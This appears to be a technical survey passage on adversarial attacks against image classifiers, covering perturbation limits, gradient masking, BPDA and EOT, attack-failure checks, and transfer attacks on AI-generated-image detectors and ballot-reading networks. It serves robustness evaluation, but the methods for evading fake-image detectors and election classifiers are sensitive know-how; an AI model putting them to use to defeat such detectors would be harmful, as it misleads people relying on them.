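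Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the 2014 paper introducing the fast gradient sign method had treated p-norm attacks as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones. They said the best defences had instead optimised the p-norm score directly and had not carried over. Croce and colleagues take a similar position for their leaderboard, calling robustness to small p-norm perturbations necessary but not sufficient. The case for calling it necessary is stronger when the budget is small, because the perturbation is then less likely to change an image's true class.

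### Other ways to limit the change

A perfect distance would put every image with the original label closer to the original than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a program with the distance and one labelled example of each class could classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Although this rules out a perfect distance, an imperfect one could still improve on p-norms. The alternatives so far each fix part of the problem, but most make the attacker's search harder.

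A map of just-noticeable differences gives every pixel its own limit. A pixel in a clear sky might be allowed to change by 2 levels and one among leaves by 12, because texture hides noise. If mᵢ is the map's value for pixel i, the limit is |δᵢ| ≤ ε × mᵢ. This is the ∞-norm with each pixel rescaled, so the best linear step is still a signed step, ε × mᵢ × sign(gᵢ), and the projection still cuts each change off at its own limit. However, the smallest change that people notice depends on the screen and the viewing distance, and many changes that are invisible one at a time may form a visible pattern together. Results from two papers are comparable only if both use the same map.

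A learned perceptual distance, such as LPIPS, compares the activations φ(x) and φ(x + δ) of a neural network. For a small perturbation the difference is about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels. If JᵀJ is invertible, the best linear step within ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ ε is

δ = ε (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g)

When J is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary 2-norm step. For a 224 × 224 colour image, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, so the attacker has to solve the system approximately. The exact permitted set may not be convex, and no formula gives the nearest point inside it. The attacker can search along the line back to the original image, or use a penalty, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does.

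Spatial deformation moves pixels instead of changing their brightness. Rotating and shifting a whole image takes only three numbers, so an attacker can try a grid of combinations without a gradient. A more flexible version gives each pixel its own displacement and interpolates the new value from neighbouring pixels. The attacker can backpropagate to the displacements, take a sign step, and clip each displacement to the limit. But letting neighbouring pixels move independently can scramble fine detail, and requiring them to move together rules out this simple projection. A limit on displacement also excludes faint noise, so it complements a p-norm limit more than it replaces it.

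The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a material and measures the work needed to rearrange one image into another:

W(x, x′) = the smallest possible value of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost per unit, such as the distance in pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its old value, and the amounts arriving must add up to its new one. Suppose a white line ten pixels tall and one pixel wide stands on a black background. The total cost is 10 for moving it sideways by one pixel and 100 for moving it by ten. The two moves have the same size in every p-norm, because each changes 20 values by 1.

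In this form, the Wasserstein distance can compare only images with the same total brightness. The Wasserstein ball is convex, but projecting onto it is a large optimisation problem. For one colour channel of a 224 × 224 image, Π has about 2.5 billion entries, although the attacker can reduce this number by allowing brightness to move only to nearby pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter's 2019 attack approximates the projection with projected Sinkhorn iterations. The distance also doesn't follow human vision closely, since moving a little brightness between neighbouring pixels adds almost nothing to the distance but can leave visible grain in a smooth sky.

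| Limit | Best linear step | Return to the permitted set |
|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm or 2-norm | Formula | Formula |
| Just-noticeable-difference map | Formula | Formula |
| Learned perceptual distance | Very large linear system | Numerical search |
| Displacement of each pixel | Formula | Formula, unless neighbours must move together |
| Wasserstein distance | Numerical search | Numerical optimisation |

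### Adjusting the norm

Two studies from 2026 keep p-norms but spread the perturbation differently. Duhme and colleagues wanted perturbations that are both sparse and smooth, and they recommend values of p from 1.3 to 1.5. The dual norm for p = 1.5 has q = 3, so the dual-norm formula makes the size of each change proportional to the square of its gradient. With gradients of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, the sizes of the changes are in the ratio 36 : 9 : 1, compared with 6 : 3 : 1 for p = 2. The linear step therefore still has a formula for these values of p, but the projection generally does not.

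One of their two measures of sparsity, the Hoyer measure, is

(√n − ‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1)

One sparsity measure is 1 when a single value has changed and 0 when all values have changed by the same amount. If two of four values change equally, it is 0.59. The researchers measured smoothness by blurring the perturbation and checking how little it changed. They expected the sparsest perturbations at p = 1, but both sparsity measures peaked near 1.3, while smoothness stopped improving at about 1.4. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was near 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

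The peak near p = 1.3 may be partly due to the attack methods. Duhme and colleagues used a 1-norm version of Auto-PGD at p = 1 and the Frank–Wolfe method from p = 1.01 upwards, and the results jump between those two values. Their text also contradicts itself on which method gives sparser perturbations.

Shirian and colleagues kept the 1-norm budget and added a cap c on the change to each value, which prevents the few bright dots that a 1-norm attack can produce. As in the 1-norm projection, the attacker moves every entry towards zero by λ, but then also limits its size to c. The attacker finds λ by repeated halving. For the perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) with a budget of 0.4 and a cap of 0.2, ignoring the pixel range, λ is 0.1 and the result is (0.2, −0.2, 0).

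On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a 1-norm budget of 20, capping the change to each value at 4/255 lowered Auto-PGD's success rate from 89.43% to 85.51%. The study's main table gives 89.03% and 84.99% for the same setting, which is also a drop of about 4 points. An attacker who uses the whole budget under this cap has to change at least 1,275 values, which is under 1% of the image. The median LPIPS distance fell by 68%, from 0.0155 to 0.0049. Shirian and colleagues interpret this as lower measured distortion and do not claim that people would not notice the change.

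The cap may appear to preserve the attack's success rate partly because the search without it is weak. On a vision transformer, a cap of 32/255 raised the success rate from 63.50% to 78.75%, even though every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap. On two networks trained to resist ∞-norm attacks, every cap tested reduced the number of Auto-PGD's successes by more than 5%, presumably because training had already made the networks resistant to small changes to many values.

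A cap shrinks the permitted set, so it can exclude some images that look different from the original, but it can't admit the shifted photograph that the 1-norm already excludes. Sharif and colleagues made the general point in 2018 that requiring several limits at once still excludes the harmless changes that any one of them excludes. Accepting an image that meets any one of several limits, as in training against several norms, still admits the harmful changes that each of them allows.

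## Defences that only hide the gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a model's design or training stops the attacker's gradient search from working without making the model robust. The model can then score well under a p-norm limit even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget, because the gradient no longer leads to them. A gradient attack also fails on a robust model, which has no adversarial examples within the budget, so a failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust. Another attacker may still find the hidden examples with a better loss, a substitute model or random search.

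### A logit gap of 110

Multiplying all the weights of the four-pixel classifier by 220 raises the logits for the original image to 220 for A and 110 for B, so the margin grows from 0.5 to 110. The classifier still assigns every image the same label, and a change of 0.0625 per pixel still reaches the boundary.

B's probability is now about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number a 32-bit float can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores B's probability as 0 and A's as 1. The cross-entropy gradient multiplies the gradient of A's logit by 1 − p_A and the gradient of B's logit by p_B. Both factors are zero, so the input gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD both leave the image unchanged, so a tester who relies on either would count it as robust.

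An attacker can instead differentiate the logit margin, which gives the gradient (660, −440, 220, −440), with the same signs as before. Moving each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its gradient lowers the margin by 176, from 110 to −66, so the model outputs B.

At smaller margins, rounding may remove only part of the gradient. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that standard 32-bit software rounds the true class's part to zero once the margin passes about 16.6, while the other classes' parts last until about 88. Multiplying the four-pixel weights by 40 gives a margin of 20, so only B's part remains. It is proportional to B's weights, (−1, 1, 0, 2), so the sign step does not change pixel 3. The margin falls by 28 instead of 32, which is still enough to change the answer.

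Barron and colleagues designed their formula to fix problems in training, and it keeps the true class's part of the gradient accurate up to a gap of about 88 as well. The formula would not help at a gap of 110, but 64-bit arithmetic would. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the exponential becomes zero beyond a gap of 103.28 in 32-bit arithmetic and 744.44 in 64-bit.

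### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues, produces very large logits in real networks. It first trains a network whose softmax divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. It then trains a second network of the same design, also at temperature T, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. The second network runs at temperature 1 when it is in use.

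In defensive distillation, the second network is trained with its logits divided by a temperature T, so it learns to make them about T times larger. At test time the temperature is set to 1, and the logits stay large. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. With logits this large, most of the wrong classes' probabilities rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradients.

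In the original tests on MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. The Carlini–Wagner attack raised it to 100% because its objective uses the difference between logits rather than the softmax output. Larger logits make the gradient of that difference larger, so it cannot vanish as the softmax gradient does.

Distillation moved adversarial examples only slightly farther from the original images. For random target classes, the average 2-norm of the perturbation was 1.76 on an ordinary MNIST network and 2.2 on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a larger relative increase but still a very small change to an image. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and distance. Raising the temperature made the older attacks fail more often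 but did not make the networks more robust.

Vanishing gradients explain most of the attacks' failures against distillation, but not all. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax was enough to make the old L-BFGS attack work again. The same change did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The version of JSMA that uses logits failed because it treats all logits alike, while distillation magnifies changes in logits that don't affect the answer.

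An attacker could also avoid the distilled network's gradients. Examples built on an ordinary network fooled the distilled one nearly every time if the ordinary network scored the target class far enough above every other class. The margin had to be about 40, compared with 20 for transfer between two ordinary networks.

Later defences had the same problem. Croce and Hein ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, and found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

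### Recovering a usable gradient

Some networks learn during training to give misleading gradients. Other defences are designed in a way that inevitably masks the gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call gradients masked this way "obfuscated", and they identify three causes and a way round each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the real defence forwards but replace the rounding with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. This is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a preprocessor g that returns roughly the image it receives, the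 simplest substitute is the identity function, which gives

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

On the original four-pixel classifier, the substituted gradient of the margin is (3, −2, 1, −2). Suppose an attacker takes sign steps of 0.02 in the direction this gradient gives. The rounding removes the first two steps, so the output doesn't change, but the attacker keeps going in the same direction. After the third step each pixel has moved by 0.06, which the defence rounds up to 0.1, and the margin drops to −0.3. Without the defence, 0.06 per pixel would not have been enough to make the margin negative, so the rounding made this image slightly easier to attack.

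The attacker usually has to use the substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another became many times less effective, because the attacker was then optimising against a different model.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker instead maximises the average loss over the randomness, a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so k random draws t₁ to tₖ give the estimate

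(1/k) × (∇L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇L(tₖ(x)))

Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 0.1 and a defence's randomness adds Gaussian noise to it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sign is right 58% of the time with one draw, 84% with the average of 25 draws, and 98% with the average of 100. Averaging removes only the random error, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that any fixed bias in the direction remains.

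Vanishing and exploding gradients typically occur when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, perhaps to clean the image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the passes together. If each of 100 passes halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. The attacker can avoid the loop with a change of variable, x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step g leaves alone:

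g(h(z)) = h(z)

The attacker then searches over z and differentiates f(h(z)), which contains no loop.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the accuracy of each defence without added adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 and random-resizing results use an ∞-norm budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and the other two use 2-norm measures.

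| Defence | Cause | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered and stochastic | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
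| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | – | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's neighbours are spaced, and Ma and colleagues proposed it for studying and detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence. Attackers needed no special gradient to defeat it. When the classifier got an adversarial example wrong with high confidence, the detector passed it as normal 97% of the time, almost the same rate as for unaltered images.

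Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the value usually leave the row the same, so the encoding gives no useful gradient, and the attackers replaced each jump with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The combination did worse because it had been trained against a weak attack.

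Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing, had dismissed an attack over many random sizes as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT. It succeeded on every image, even though they counted a success only if the network gave the target class in all ten random trials.

Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generative model can produce. The attackers used a change of variable to find adversarial examples among the generator's images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. They succeeded for every image, with an average distortion only about 1.4 times as large as for the undefended classifier. But the real defence searches for the closest image imperfectly, which changed the adversarial examples enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images. Part of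 the measured robustness therefore came from errors in the defence's search.

The other two papers, by Mądry and colleagues and by Na and colleagues, used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy of either defence. Na and colleagues' variant kept 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget. Nine papers from one conference can't give a general failure rate, but all nine had passed peer review, and standard iterative attacks had not exposed the problem.

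### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. Each breaks a rule that a competent attack should satisfy.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | An iterative attack can make the same move and then improve on it, so it has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack and also has the gradient |
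| An attack with no budget limit fails on some images | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | A gradient search should do better than blind guessing, even with 100,000 or more guesses |
| A larger budget does not increase success | The larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one |

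Two of the nine defences had already shown signs of a hidden gradient in their own papers. Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on attack images built using another adversarially trained network. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5% of the time.

A warning sign shows that the attack fell short, but not why. The cause may be the model, too few steps, or a bug. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for instance, better tuning alone was enough for a gradient attack to outperform Square Attack, so the gradients were still useful, though hard to use.

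### A defence that passes all five

A defence can hide its gradient without showing any of these signs, so their absence is weaker evidence than their presence. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but later papers on random defences began to treat it as a complete test. Parametric Noise Injection, for example, adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how strong the noise should be. The paper that introduced it reported that it passed all five checks, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it still hides its gradient.

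Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise. They attacked these networks using ten-step PGD with five restarts, first with ordinary gradients and then with gradients averaged over 25 random draws for the ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The table shows results for the simplest version of the noise on weights.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy without noise | With noise, ordinary PGD | With noise, averaged gradients |
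|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In all 16 combinations of noise, network and budget, the noise seemed to help against ordinary PGD, but accuracy fell below the plain network's once the attacker averaged the gradients (expectation over transformation, or EOT). The checks probably missed this because moderate noise weakens one-step and iterative attacks together. PGD still beats FGSM and larger budgets still do more damage, so the results keep the expected order even though all the accuracies are too high. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but say it may still not catch every case.

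Recent papers still argue from such comparisons. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which studies an object detector built from spiking neurons, takes the failure of transferred examples as evidence against masking but leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) infers genuine robustness from similar results across attack types. But in its table, BPDA with EOT succeeds 31.5% of the time and Square Attack 24.3%, so the attack that accounts for masking was stronger.

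### Checking the attack itself

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators for finding faults in the attack's run on each image, instead of comparing final accuracies.

| Indicator | What the tester measures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is exactly zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, across 100 random points within a 2-norm of 0.001 | EOT |
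| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real one | Include every part of the defence |
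| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget limit | A different loss |

The tester checks the first two indicators before the attack, on a small sample of images, because the full attack would be pointless if the gradients were unusable. The first indicator would catch the zero gradient at a logit gap of 110. The tester checks the next three after the attack, and the last one if the attack still fails without an explanation. The remedies for transfer failure and unconstrained failure are hard to automate, since a person has to work out which loss or substitute would suit the defence.

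Silent success is caused by the attack's code, not by the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries at the time, which returned the last image of the run even if an earlier one had fooled the model. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that a program has none. A stronger attack may still succeed even if no indicator is triggered.

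### Reinforcement learning in 2026

In June 2026, Zou, Singelée and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that training image classifiers with reinforcement learning makes them much harder to attack with PGD. During training, the network picks a class, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time completely at random, and receives a reward only if the class is right. A six-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% after ordinary training. Accuracy on normal images fell only from 90.74% to 88.50%.

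The evaluation used a 2-norm budget of 7, which is 14 times the usual one. Spread evenly, this budget would change every colour value by 32 levels. The other tests suggest gradient masking rather than genuine robustness of 56%, which would be extraordinary at that size.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2-norm of 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Examples built on an ordinary network, 2-norm of 7 | 5.81% | 8.29% |
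| PGD, ∞-norm of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| APGD, targeted | 13.58% | 13.73% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |

The second row is the most informative because it has the same norm and budget as the first. Perturbations built on an ordinary network of the same design cut the new network's accuracy to 8.29%. Its robust accuracy at this budget can't be higher than that, so PGD overstated it by at least 47 points. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is the second warning sign. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but does not remove them.

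The fifth sign also appears. When the 2-norm budget rose from 0.5 to 2, the new network's accuracy under PGD fell only from 71.17% to 69.05%, while the ordinary network's fell from 53.86% to 17.59%. The transfer test covered only the larger budget, so some of the new network's 17-point lead at the usual budget of 0.5 could be real.

Zou and colleagues attribute the effect to smaller and less stable gradients. Unless numerical limits interfere, size alone should matter little, because PGD rescales each step to a fixed length. The gradients' changing direction is a better explanation. On the ordinary network, consecutive gradients during the attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed in similar directions. On the new network, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled. Repeatedly overshooting a maximum would produce the same pattern, and APGD's shrinking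 steps and momentum reduce such overshooting. Under APGD, the new network's advantage nearly disappeared.

PGD also seems to have been weak in general in these experiments. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at a 2-norm of 7, and a pretrained one kept 67.61%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of deeper networks, but an undefended classifier should not stay that accurate under such large perturbations, so it is more likely that the attack failed.

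The combination of reinforcement learning and adversarial training is harder to judge. It kept 36.27% accuracy under cross-entropy APGD, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. In the Square Attack column, the figures were 32.41% and 19.55%. The gain persists under attacks that defeat plain reinforcement learning, so at least some of it may be real. But training took about 20 times as many passes through the data, and the combined network also masks its gradients. At a 2-norm of 7, PGD left it 48.63% accurate, while examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network left it only 22.56% accurate. Zou and colleagues did not run an attack designed for networks trained this way, and they acknowledge that one might reveal further weaknesses.

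## Why defences are tested against an attacker who knows everything

Researchers usually test a defence by giving the attacker everything: the weights, the training method and a full description of the defence. Few real attackers have that much, so the practice needs a justification. The usual argument has five steps:

1. Calling a model robust means claiming that no permitted perturbation makes it fail.
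2. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.
3. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything that an attacker with less knowledge can do.
4. Defenders cannot count on keeping a model secret.
5. Testers should therefore use full knowledge and build an attack for the particular defence.

### A claim about every perturbation

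A model is robust on an image x with true class y if it answers y at x + δ for every δ within the budget. One counterexample refutes this claim, but failed attacks do not prove it, because they test only a tiny fraction of the permitted images. In an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to about 10^3,780 permitted images. The claim also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Athalye and colleagues write that a strong defence must resist these as well as existing attacks within its threat model.

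Some defenders don't need to claim robustness against an attacker who knows everything. The operator of a spam filter, for example, may only want to make attacks harder. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against an adaptive black-box attacker, to see whether defences that fail against white-box attacks might still work against this weaker one. Defending against a weaker attacker is a reasonable aim, but a white-box test is the wrong way to evaluate it, and the defender has to state what the attacker may see and how many queries the attacker may send.

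### What a failed attack shows

For N test images, the true robust accuracy is

R = (1/N) × Σᵢ min C(xᵢ + δ)

where C is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the minimum runs over every permitted δ. An attack tries only some of these perturbations. The minimum over a few of them can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the measured figure is never below R.

Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy if the tester combines the results image by image, as AutoAttack does, and counts an image as correctly classified only when every attack fails on it. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this combined accuracy instead of the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

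Failed attacks do give some evidence of robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST model that came with a proof of robustness for most of the test images. The model's accuracy under attack was 93.96%, and the proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which differ by only 64 images out of 10,000. Most models have no such proof, so confidence in their measured robust accuracy depends entirely on the quality of the attack.

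### Does more knowledge always help?

A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and run any black-box attack, so a model that resists every white-box attack also resists every black-box one. But a model that fails a white-box test may still resist an attacker who can only send it a few queries.

This argument concerns the best available attack, which a tester may not choose. The difference matters for a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, outputs of (3.00, 2.99) become (3.00, 0), but a tiny change to (3.00, 3.01) gives (0, 3.01). The network's output is full of such jumps, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. The defence's designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein's results show how much the choice of attack matters.

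| Attack | Uses gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.28% |
| FAB | Yes | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Yes | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Yes | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | No | 20.44% |
| All four, image by image | – | 18.50% |

An attacker who knows everything about this defence knows that its gradients are unreliable and can switch to random search. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the same advice in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, after attacking thirteen published defences, including this one. They found that black-box methods can sometimes optimise a loss that is hard to differentiate.

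### Can a defender rely on secrecy?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Security engineers still follow this principle, because designs leak and are hard to replace, while a key is short and easy to change.

The analogy with classifiers is imperfect, because a white-box attacker also has the weights, which are the closest thing a classifier has to a key. A defender could fairly object that this is like giving a codebreaker the key. But weights make a poor key, because developers often publish them, attackers can approximate them, and retraining the network may not stop old perturbations from working.

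Even a private model may consist mostly of public parts. One well-known detector of AI-generated images applies a linear classifier to 768 features from CLIP, an image model that anyone can download, so only the classifier's weights could be secret.

Attackers can also reconstruct a model from its answers, which is called model extraction. Reconstructing the four-pixel classifier from the start takes five queries if it returns probabilities. The logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. An all-black image gives A a probability of 0.5, so the margin there is 0. With only pixel 1 at full brightness, the probability is 0.953 and the margin is 3. Three more queries, one for each remaining pixel, give margins of −2, 1 and −2. The attacker now has the exact gradient of the margin, (3, −2, 1, −2), without access to the weights.

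There is no such shortcut for a deep network, so the attacker collects the model's answers to many images and trains a substitute on them. Defenders can make this harder by limiting queries or by returning only a label. But the attack works as long as perturbations computed from the substitute's gradients also fool the original, even if the substitute isn't an exact copy.

### Perturbations that transfer between models

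Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured how well perturbations transfer between detectors of AI-generated images. They used seven detectors and ran ten steps of PGD to maximise the average loss over M of them:

(1/M) × (L₁(x + δ, y) + … + L_M(x + δ, y))

They perturbed both real and generated images and scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that ranks every pair wrongly scores 0. The table gives the AUROC for the CLIP-based detector described above and for two convolutional networks, all at an ∞-norm budget of 16/255.

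| Source of the perturbation | CLIP-based detector | Convolutional detector A | Convolutional detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CLIP-based detector | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Convolutional detector B | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All six detectors other than the target | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

A perturbation made by attacking a single detector worked well only on detectors with a similar design, so an attacker with one substitute would have to guess the target's design. Attacking six detectors at once removed the need to guess, and the seven held-out detectors fell to between 0.02 and 0.36.

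That experiment favours the attacker, since the six often included close relatives of the target. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore tried perturbations from all seven on five detectors that other researchers had trained independently. At 16/255, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.34 on one and from 0.78 to 0.15 on another. The other three fell less, from 0.78 to 0.60, from 0.70 to 0.56 and from 0.89 to 0.67, so secrecy protected them only partly. Random noise within the same limits did far less damage than the attack.

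The perturbations were also larger than an attacker might want, and Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling them imperceptible. Lossy compression could weaken the perturbations in practice, but they saved the images without it. Still, in one demonstration, they changed the verdict of a commercial detector, Sightengine. It first rated a faked news photograph as fake with 70% confidence. After they added a perturbation computed on a different detector, it rated the picture as real with 91% confidence.

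Eddoubi and colleagues describe their image dataset as a test that can show a detector is not robust but cannot prove that it is, because a detector that passes may still fail against an attack built for it.

### Printed ballots

Sometimes the public has a claim to know how a system works. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They gave their attacker full access because, they argue, elections need openness to earn trust. They cite a US voting-equipment standard that forbids manufacturers to make their specifications proprietary. The sentence they quote only partly supports their assumption, because it mentions specifications but not trained weights.

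Kamal and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into a company that prints ballots and adds faint noise to the empty bubbles. They trained four classifiers of their own, none of them used in elections, and attacked images of 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles. A panel of six election-security experts decided by majority vote the largest perturbation budgets that people would not notice, which were 16/255 for the ∞-norm and 20 for the 1-norm on images of 2,000 pixels. The researchers then printed and scanned the attacked images and cleaned the scans with a denoising network before classifying them.

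| Classifier | ∞-norm, digital | ∞-norm, printed | 1-norm, digital | 1-norm, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT, a vision transformer | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

An accuracy of 50% often meant that the classifier read every bubble as a vote, whether it was blank or filled. After printing, the attack was almost as effective as before against the transformer but had nearly no effect on ResNet-20.

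Kamal and colleagues built each set of perturbations with access to the classifier they then tested, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer between models. It shows that an attacker can know the classifier without knowing the whole system. The attacks seem to have targeted the classifier alone, without the printer, scanner or denoiser. By the reasoning about failed attacks, ResNet-20's 97.1% is only an upper bound. An attacker who simulated the printing process while computing the perturbation might do much better.

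### Fitting the attack to the defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which loses its value once the designers use it to improve the model.

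In 2020, Croce and Hein showed how much weak tests can overstate robustness. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The gap was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for eight. One MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, the published figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, but it came from a 200-step attack with 180 restarts. Nine models with random components also did worse than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

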